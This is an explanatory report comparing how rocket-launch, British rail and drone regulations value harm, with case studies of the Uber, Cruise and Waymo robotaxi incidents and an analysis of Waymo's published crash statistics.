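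Insurance also leaves out the worst outcomes. FAA's *Financial Responsibility* cautions that the maximum probable loss is not the maximum possible loss. The FAA never requires more than $500 million of third-party insurance, and the government may pay successful claims above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. An operator therefore doesn't bear the full cost of a catastrophe, like the small developer whose assets run out after one death.

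### A price and a multiplier on British railways

British law requires rail companies to keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, this has meant that a company must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025) explains how the Office of Rail and Road, the rail regulator, applies this test.

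To measure the benefit, a company converts injuries into fractions of a death. A major injury counts as 1/10, a minor injury serious enough to report as 1/200, and any other minor injury as 1/1,000. The company multiplies the total by the value of preventing a fatality, the British counterpart of the VSL. The Department for Transport sets this value, and *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*, from the rail industry's safety body RSSB, records an update to it in the 2025–26 financial year.

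Suppose a company is considering warning lights at a level crossing. They would last 20 years and cost £500,000 to install and maintain, but save £100,000 in damage and other operating costs. Each year they would prevent an average of 0.004 deaths, 0.008 major injuries and 0.04 reportable minor injuries. Assume that preventing a death is worth £2.5 million, and ignore discounting:

- harm prevented per year: 0.004 + 0.008/10 + 0.04/200 = 0.005 deaths or their equivalent
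- safety benefit over 20 years: 0.005 × 20 × £2.5 million = £250,000
- net cost: £500,000 − £100,000 = £400,000
- ratio of cost to benefit: £400,000 ÷ £250,000 = 1.6

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the lights, because they cost 1.6 times what they are worth. British law requires the company to ask whether that ratio is grossly disproportionate, and the regulator's guidance gives no threshold. ORR's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions*, a review by the engineering firm Arup, cites a rule of thumb from the national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. For risks to the public, the ratio can reach somewhere between 2 and 10 before the cost is grossly disproportionate, with higher ratios allowed for higher risks. Since 1.6 is below that range, the company should install the lights by this standard.

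At the assumed price, the rule of thumb sets a spending limit of between £5 million and £25 million for each death prevented. The multiplier does not apply to property damage. The company subtracts the damage it avoids from the cost of the lights, so preventing £100,000 of damage justifies spending £100,000, while preventing £100,000 of injury can justify spending up to £1 million.

The result depends on where the savings go in the formula. Arup found that Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, had been adding them to the safety benefit in its level-crossing tool. This gives £500,000 ÷ £350,000, or 1.4, for the same lights. Both methods always give the same answer on whether a measure's benefits exceed its cost, but Network Rail's makes an expensive measure look less disproportionate. Network Rail planned to introduce a new tool, closer to the industry's guidance, in March 2025.

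Under the test, companies must count reduced risk to passengers, workers and the public, but only their own costs. If a measure slows trains, the company can count lost revenue and compensation but not passengers' inconvenience. Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant. The company must also judge each piece of equipment separately, so it can't reject a proportionate precaution at one crossing because thousands of similar crossings would need it too.

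The calculation alone doesn't settle the matter. Companies must first follow established good practice, and the regulator expects most everyday decisions to need no detailed calculation. Removing an existing safeguard is harder to justify than declining to add one. Gilmartin, in *Is there a balance between safety and costs?*, writes that it is extremely hard to justify making safety worse to save money.

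Few worked examples of these decisions are public. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026) reports that Network Rail has used its new tool on recommendations from three accident investigations. After a collision near Salisbury, Network Rail decided that changing existing train protection equipment wasn't reasonably practicable and wouldn't have addressed the poor grip between wheels and rails. After a derailment in Norfolk and a collision with a fallen tree in Dundee, it accepted recommendations on managing vegetation because the safety benefit exceeded the cost. An ordinary cost-benefit test would also have approved the vegetation work, so those decisions don't show how much extra Network Rail will pay for safety.

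### Drones and the people below

Many countries assess drone flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities, published the current version, 2.5, in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). SORA covers flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but don't need the full certification of a passenger aircraft. Its target is less than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have no part in the flight. JARUS chose this number to match the risk that crewed aircraft already pose to such people. SORA has separate targets for mid-air collisions.

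An operator first grades the flight by the drone's size and top speed and by the highest population density beneath it. A drone up to 3 metres across that flies no faster than 35 metres per second is graded 4 over small farms and 6 over a suburb. For one up to 8 metres across with a top speed of 75 metres per second, the grades are 5 and 7. Each tenfold rise in population density usually adds one grade, as does each step up in size. Flights still graded above 7 after any safety measures fall outside SORA.

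The grade accounts for impact energy partly through the drone's size and speed. Version 2.5 uses speed where the previous version used typical kinetic energy, according to *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. *M2*, guidance that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority planned to amend in October 2026, assumes that most impacts are fatal. One exception is a drone sliding along the ground with less than 290 joules, roughly the energy of a 3 kg drone moving at 50 km/h. An operator who cuts the risk to people by about 90%, for instance with a parachute, can lower the grade by one, and a 99% cut lowers it by two.

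The same guidance gives the area in which a crashing drone could kill someone, which is 65 square metres for a 3-metre drone. This makes it possible to estimate how reliable the drone has to be. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, the top of the suburban range, there are on average 0.325 people in such an area. If everyone there is outdoors and dies, the drone can crash at most once in 325,000 hours to meet the target:

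0.325 deaths per crash ÷ 325,000 hours = 1 death per million hours

Over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, one crash in 3,250 flight hours would be acceptable. A parachute that cut the risk by 90% would relax the suburban requirement to one crash in 32,500 hours. Few operators could demonstrate such rates by flying, so SORA converts them into six levels of requirements for design, training and maintenance. Where the risk is low, the operator can often just declare that it complies. For the most demanding requirements, the regulator or another qualified body has to check the evidence.

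This process doesn't take the drone's price into account, so a $2,000 drone and a $200,000 one with the same size and speed get the same grade over the same street. JARUS excludes financial loss, and leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment because countries differ in how much they worry about it. The European version, in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), keeps the same target for deaths and also excludes liability and insurance.

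SORA leaves out nonfatal injuries too. JARUS prefers to count deaths because authorities nearly always know about them and can count them easily. This would be a poor reason to leave nonfatal injuries out of a car's objective, since those injuries account for most of the full social cost of road crashes.

### What carries over to cars

| | US rocket launches | British railways | Drones under SORA |
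|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Limit on casualties per launch | Price per death, with a multiplier | Limit on deaths per flight hour |
| People it protects | The public | Passengers, workers and the public | People not involved in the flight |
| Nonfatal injuries | Serious ones count as much as deaths | Count as fractions of a death | Don't count |
| Vehicle's own value | Doesn't count | Avoided damage lowers the cost of safety | Doesn't count |
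| Who sets the number | FAA | Department for Transport sets the price, and case law sets the test | JARUS, with adoption by national or EU authorities |

The rules for rockets and drones protect bystanders more than participants. JARUS reasons that people involved in a flight should give informed consent to its risks. This distinction is harder to draw on roads, where the same person may be a robotaxi passenger in the morning and a pedestrian in the afternoon. People in other cars chose to travel, but they didn't agree to share the road with a particular company's software.

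These numerical limits work badly for cars because cars make so many trips. If 200 rockets a year each just met the launch limit, they would cause about one casualty every 50 years. A robotaxi fleet making a million trips a day at the same limit would cause 100 casualties a day. The drone target would also be too lax. At an average of 25 mph, Americans drive about 3.6 million hours for each road death, so a fleet that killed one person per million hours would have about 3.6 times the average American death rate per hour of driving.

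A stricter limit on the risk of a whole trip still wouldn't determine how much of that risk a robotaxi's planner should use at one junction and how much it should save for the next. Launch and drone operators can do most of their calculations beforehand, then postpone the flight or move it away from people. A robotaxi has to go where people are, and it makes thousands of small choices on each trip. Putting a price on risk lets the planner weigh the danger against the delay each time.

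The railway approach therefore fits a car's objective best, provided the objective also includes the time that passengers and other motorists lose. A railway can leave out its passengers' inconvenience, but lost time is nearly the whole cost of slowing a car beside parked vehicles. An engineer could then multiply the cost of harm by a factor, as British railways do. A factor of ten has the same effect on the car's speed as overestimating the danger tenfold, which in the parked-car example cost much less than underestimating it tenfold. The engineer would have to apply the same factor to the extra crashes that passengers would have if slow robotaxis led them to drive themselves.

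## What have serious crashes shown about harms a system did not weigh?

Engineers can only weight or limit a harm that somebody has thought of, and crash investigations sometimes reveal harms that nobody had. Investigators can establish what the software did and what its designers said they wanted, but Uber, Cruise and Waymo haven't published the weights in their planners, so the weights behind a decision can only be inferred. Anyone who attributes a crash to those weights also has to rule out that the car failed to recognise the person, in which case no weight on injury would have helped, and that the company relied on a safeguard that didn't work.

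### A test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The timings below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

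| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's label for the woman | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the last two predictions |
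| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Pause ends; alarm sounds and gentle slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | Employee takes the wheel |

Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was walking across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have expected her to cross away from a crossing, and would have predicted her path only from her movement. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing that way.

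Uber built in the pause deliberately and told investigators it was worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently. It defined an emergency as any situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the employee took over. It then braked as hard as those limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed the car gently.

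Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have activated, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

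### What a needless stop is worth

When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The next table shows estimates of how fast it would have hit her if it had started braking then. The estimated risk of death is based on the curve fitted earlier to Monfort and Mueller's results, and may be too low for a tall vehicle like this one.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Risk of death |
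|---|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph | 34% |
| Uber's limits, without the pause | 35 mph | 18% |
| The same, but braking builds up four times as fast | 23 mph | 2% |
| Everything the tyres could deliver | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered at least as much as the pause. It keeps the ride smooth, because a sudden change in braking throws people forward. In ordinary traffic the gradual buildup harms nobody, but here the car would have covered most of the remaining distance before braking fully.

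Needless braking can cause rear-end crashes. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the car from behind. The count doesn't separate out those that followed sudden braking, but it makes the worry reasonable. Suppose a hard stop carries a 1 in 100 chance of a rear-end crash that moderately injures the driver behind. Using the 2019 crash costs, a false alarm then has an expected cost of about $4,700. Braking for a real pedestrian, with the faster build-up, cuts the risk of death by 32 percentage points, which is worth about $3.6 million. The car should therefore brake at once if the chance that the hazard is real exceeds about 1 in 770.

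Delaying braking for a second to confirm a hazard makes sense only if the planner gives the pedestrian's life very little weight, or if somebody else will brake in the meantime. Uber was counting on the human operator to brake. Its stated reason for the delay was false alarms, not comfort, and its test cars had stopped carrying passengers four months before the crash. The Tempe crash therefore doesn't show engineers knowingly ranking a smooth ride above a life. But because the operator didn't brake in time, the delay had the same effect as an objective that ranked them that way.

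### Was the objective to blame?

The crash owed more to perception than to how the system weighed harms. Uber reran the scene in simulation with its software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. This software recognised the woman 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, early enough to avoid her. With that much warning, giving her safety almost any weight would have been enough to make the car brake in time.

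The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, but it also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, which left the company without effective ways to keep its operators attentive. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars. By February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, so it had good reason to doubt that someone would always be watching during the pause.

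The system was designed not to brake hard when braking could only soften an impact, which is hard to explain except as a fault in the objective. Fear of false alarms can justify a pause, but a hazard that is still there after a second of checking is more likely to be real. The rule in effect treated a collision at 39 mph as no worse than one at 23 mph, as do the research objectives that give every collision the same penalty.

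After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, let the car brake hard to reduce an impact, and left Volvo's system switched on. It reported no increase in false alarms. Its cars were then driving no faster than 25 mph, so this doesn't prove the original worry was groundless at 45 mph.

### A robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

The Cruise crash is different because the first collision was probably unavoidable and the worst decision came afterwards. Cruise commissioned two reports on the crash and filed them with Californian regulators (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how the company dealt with officials, and the engineering firm Exponent investigated the car.

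At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a junction against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent reconstructed what followed, counting from the moment the taxi touched her:

- 0.78 seconds before: she lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead. This is the last moment at which braking could have prevented contact.
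- 0.25 seconds before: the taxi begins to brake and steer.
- 0 seconds: it hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel runs over her.
- 1.78 seconds after: it stops.
- 1.83 seconds after: it moves off again with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.
- 8.8 seconds after: it stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet.

Exponent thought a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either. But an alert driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

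The taxi drove on because its software classified the collision as a side impact, which it treated as mild. After a severe collision, the taxi would make an emergency stop and stay put, but after a milder one it would pull over to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. The woman was lying so low that the laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. Even under the milder response, the taxi should have stayed where it was because it was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane.

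### A rule for clearing the road

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the manoeuvre that injured the woman was meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision. This is a sensible aim, and partly meant to protect third parties, because a car stopped in a live lane holds up other people and may cause a second crash.

The taxi had no effective way to check that nobody was underneath it. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second before moving again, far too short a time for a remote employee to look at the video. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them, but it did not track them or identify them as part of a person. The taxi eventually stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

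A rough calculation suggests how strict such a check should be. Suppose staying put would delay 30 vehicles by two minutes each and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a second crash with one moderate injury. The expected cost is about $500. A serious injury costs about $2 million, so the car should move only if the chance that moving seriously injures someone is below about 1 in 4,000. A car that has just struck a person can hardly ever establish that the risk is that low, wherever it detects the impact.

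Cruise's software did account for injury, however. It ranked collisions by how likely they were to hurt someone, and it treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle as a person. Exponent therefore concluded that the failure to keep recognising the woman as a pedestrian didn't affect the response, and that the root cause was the mistake about where she was. This was therefore mainly a failure of perception, but the design made the mistake much more harmful because it allowed a car that had just hit somebody to drive on based on one uncertain estimate.

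Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said a car running the updated version would have stayed still. It estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles by then, so road testing could easily have failed to reveal the problem.

### What the crash cost Cruise

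The organisational failure came the next day, 3 October. By that morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the woman. According to Quinn Emanuel, the company's leaders were fixated on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the original collision. They showed officials a video and left it to "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise concentrated on who had caused the collision and neglected the harm its own car had added, which was much the same mistake as scoring only at-fault crashes.

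Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm represented both Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and two days later the company stopped driverless operations everywhere. Many of its leaders lost their jobs and it cut its workforce by 24%. Three fines followed in 2024:

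- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to NHTSA
- $500,000 in the federal criminal case.

In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

The three fines total $2.1 million, which is close to the average social cost of one serious injury only by coincidence. All three punished the company for what it told or didn't tell officials, and none was based on the harm of dragging someone 20 feet. Losing the permit cost far more than the fines, but the suspension also rested partly on the missing disclosure. A company could reasonably conclude from these penalties that it must report crashes fully, but it would learn much less about how heavily its software should weigh the injury.

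### Robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

Smart Cities Dive reports that Cruise had also faced complaints in San Francisco about cars that became stranded in traffic or got in the way of emergency vehicles. Such complaints give developers good reason to program cars to keep out of the way. At Waymo, a feature meant to do this led cars to drive past school buses when children might have been crossing.

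US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may step out from behind it. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta that had its stop arm out. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

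Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to software features meant to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. A car would stop correctly for a school bus, then calculate that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo changed the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for the bus.

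This is the best documented of the three cases as a fault in the objective, because the company itself described two conflicting goals and said which one took priority. That ranking was also badly wrong at any plausible prices. Waiting 30 seconds costs the people in an average vehicle about 28 cents. If the car were also holding up a bus with 40 people on it, the total would still be under $8. Even then, at the current value of a statistical life, the car should wait if driving on carries more than about a 1 in 2 million chance of killing a child. In fact, a bus with its stop arm out is meant to stay stopped, so the car saved it no time by moving.

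Perception also contributed. The features had been in the software for some time, but this behaviour appeared only after an update released in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The faulty ranking had been harmless while the software seldom classified the car as blocking a bus. This is a good reason to examine priorities directly, because a clean driving record may only mean that two goals haven't yet conflicted.

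Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It also said the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working as the cars passed the buses. That lowers the risk, but a child in front of a bus may be as hard to detect as a pedestrian behind a parked van.

Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and had installed it in all 3,067 affected systems by 17 November. But the Austin school district reported another violation on 1 December, one of about 20 that school year, according to CBT News. School authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined because it believed the fixes were sufficient.

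An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote employee in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car's first decision was right and the employee's wrong answer overrode it, so a better ranking of goals would not have helped. A stricter design might have kept the car stopped despite one person's answer while its cameras could still detect the stop arms.

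On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet made a finding. If the later incidents resemble the one in January, Waymo corrected the objective but left a weakness in its remote assistance. If the cars were instead driving on by themselves, either the new ranking was incomplete or the software failed to recognise the signals it was supposed to obey.

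## Do published safety records count harm to people or damage to cars?

Anyone judging a fleet of automated cars has to choose what to count, as an engineer does when writing an objective. The simplest safety record, a count of every crash, mostly measures damage to cars. In the 2019 US accounts, 84% of damaged vehicles were in crashes that hurt nobody, and those crashes caused only 7% of the total social harm.

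Companies, insurers and researchers also use narrower measures, and each has its own gap.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | Any contact, or any crash that police record | How badly anyone was hurt |
| Property claims | Other people's insurance claims for damage | Injuries, and damage the insured party isn't liable for |
| Bodily injury claims | Other people's insurance claims for injuries | Injuries the insured party isn't liable for |
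| Airbag deployments | Crashes violent enough to set off an airbag | Most collisions with pedestrians and cyclists |
| Serious injuries | Crashes that seriously hurt or killed someone | Minor and moderate injuries, about a third of the social cost |
| Deaths | Crashes that killed someone | Nonfatal injuries, 61% of the social cost |

Counting all reportable crashes or only those that injure people can change who looks safer. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded institute IIHS, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Austin in 2024. Per million miles, Waymo had 3.60 crashes that a person would have reported to police, and human drivers had 3.48. But human drivers had 1.42 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo had none. Waymo's 3.60 rate comes from only two crashes, so the comparison shows that the two measures can rank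 drivers differently but is very weak evidence about who was safer in Austin.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes far more safety data than its competitors. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. For each type of crash, Waymo compares its total with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the counts, assuming that crashes are independent and that the human rate is exact.

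| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64% to 92% |

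The crash rates for human drivers come from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and exclude freeways. Waymo raises the human rate for injuries of any severity to account for crashes not reported to police. It does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its own cars look slightly worse by comparison.

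Waymo also weights the human crash rate by where in each city its cars drive. Human drivers have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco benchmark and 0.10 on the Phoenix one, so a national average would be a poor comparison for either city.

Comparisons can also mislead when one rate counts crashed vehicles and the other counts crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each driver, but it looks twice as dangerous when compared with one crash in 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both its robotaxis and human drivers.

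Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. If it counted only airbags that went off in its own vehicles, its reported reduction in airbag crashes would be 95% instead of 82%, but the record would omit the people in the other car.

The weakest result is a 48% reduction in rear-end injury crashes, which account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. The Waymo was probably in front in most of them. Teoh and colleagues found 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended a driverless Waymo and two in which the Waymo rear-ended another vehicle.

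Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), in a peer-reviewed journal. It covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, injury crashes were below the human benchmarks by 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists, 82% for motorcyclists and 96% at intersections. The reductions have persisted as the mileage has since grown almost fivefold.

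### What an outside study found

Teoh and colleagues sorted the crashes themselves instead of relying on Waymo's sorting. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from all companies for 2021 to 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then dropped incidents on private land, those with a person driving and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. For nearly all the rest, 736 in total, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

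Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

The reasonable-person test is subjective, but its results broadly match police involvement. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes that the researchers judged reportable and 16% of those they judged not reportable. A filter like this is clearly necessary, because in 41% of Waymo's reported crashes with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

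In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) give San Francisco crash rates for human ride-hailing drivers, supervised test cars and driverless cars. The rates range from 14.1 to 63.9 crashes per million miles, yet Waymo and Cruise reported no injuries from their driverless pilots.

The IIHS study is much less informative about people outside vehicles, because its Waymo sample included only one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, with an uncertainty interval from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. The good evidence on pedestrians and cyclists comes from Waymo's own larger count.

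The two comparisons find similar reductions in injury crashes, but their rates are very different. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues report 0.28 and 1.49. They left out many minor complaints of pain, didn't correct for unreported human crashes and averaged over whole urban areas. The human benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's is more than five times theirs. Comparing Waymo's own figure of 0.67 with the IIHS human rate of 1.49 is unfair to Waymo but still shows a 55% reduction. The finding that Waymo has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers therefore looks secure, but the size of the reduction depends on the benchmark.

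### What insurance claims add

Liability insurance pays when the insured person or company is legally responsible for someone else's loss. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims.

The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles by Waymo. According to Insurance Journal, its human baseline came from more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles between 2016 and 2021, adjusted for the ZIP codes where Waymo drove. Waymo had 76% fewer property claims per mile than this baseline and no injury claims.

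The second study covered 25.3 million miles and used a baseline of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Future Transport News reports nine property claims against Waymo, 88% fewer than human drivers would have had, and two injury claims, 92% fewer. These percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. With only two injury claims, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment, Waymo (2024) reports reductions of 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims.

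Claims data include many crashes that police never hear about, and the reporting rules are more consistent. But claims depend on legal liability. Waymo reasonably treats the low numbers as strong evidence that it wasn't responsible for the vast majority of its collisions, but they are a poor count of the people hurt. At Waymo's average rate, 25.3 million miles would include about 17 injury crashes, compared with two claims. In the other crashes, somebody else was presumably liable or the injured person never claimed against Waymo.

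These studies also count claims without weighting them by severity, so a sprained wrist and a broken spine each count once. Adding up the payments would help only partly, because when someone is killed, courts in most states award nothing for that person's own loss of life.

### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human-driver standard far too low. The average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that a car can beat this average without being safe, and they consider it equally legitimate to compare a robotaxi with a person driving well.

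Waymo replies that it wants to measure the change from today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. In other research it has compared its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road. The reply is fair if the question is whether replacing an average driver reduces harm, but it doesn't settle whether the cars give enough weight to harm. A car could outperform the average driver because that average includes drunk drivers, and still pass parked vehicles too fast.

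A second complaint is that the data come from the company. Federal law requires the crash reports, though, and Waymo lets anyone download its counts and mileage. Outsiders can check much of the sorting, as IIHS did, but they can't check the mileage. The serious-injury count depends on police reports. When Waymo can't get one in time, it marks the crash as unknown, so the total of three is a minimum.

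Many of the cars are also empty, including 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample. Of the crashes involving those empty cars, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 involving occupied cars. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit unless empty trips add traffic. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop in injury crashes.

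The records are most limited on deaths, which Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test separately. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about six per 271.3 million miles. Waymo has three confirmed crashes with serious injury or death, and anywhere from none to all three could have been fatal. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time, so three would be weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

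According to Quartz (2026), analysts also note that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. These results provide little evidence about how the cars perform on motorways or in snow.

### The federal reporting order

Most public information about US robotaxi crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order. Since 2021 it has required named companies to report crashes that occur while automation is driving or within 30 seconds of its driving. NHTSA last amended the order in April 2025, with effect from 16 June. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the current rules for cars that drive themselves:

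- A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, a vehicle needs towing or somebody hits a vulnerable road user.
- It has until the 15th of the following month to report other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck another vehicle or an object.

Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that, under the new $1,000 threshold, a company no longer has to report a crash in which another driver bumps its robotaxi and does $800 of damage, with no other serious consequences. NHTSA says such reports seldom helped it find defects. Dropping them should make the database a better record of harm, although the total number of reported crashes will fall after June 2025 partly because the rule changed.

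The threshold may exclude some minor injuries. If the driver who bumped the robotaxi has a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital, the crash still seems to need no report under NHTSA's description, because without a hospital visit the test is property damage. However, Waymo describes reporting as compulsory for any alleged injury, so it may report such crashes anyway.

The order doesn't require companies to report mileage either. Teoh and colleagues want them to report it by month, by place and by whether a person was supervising. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add it, saying the order is an early warning of defects and not a scorecard. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen the question.

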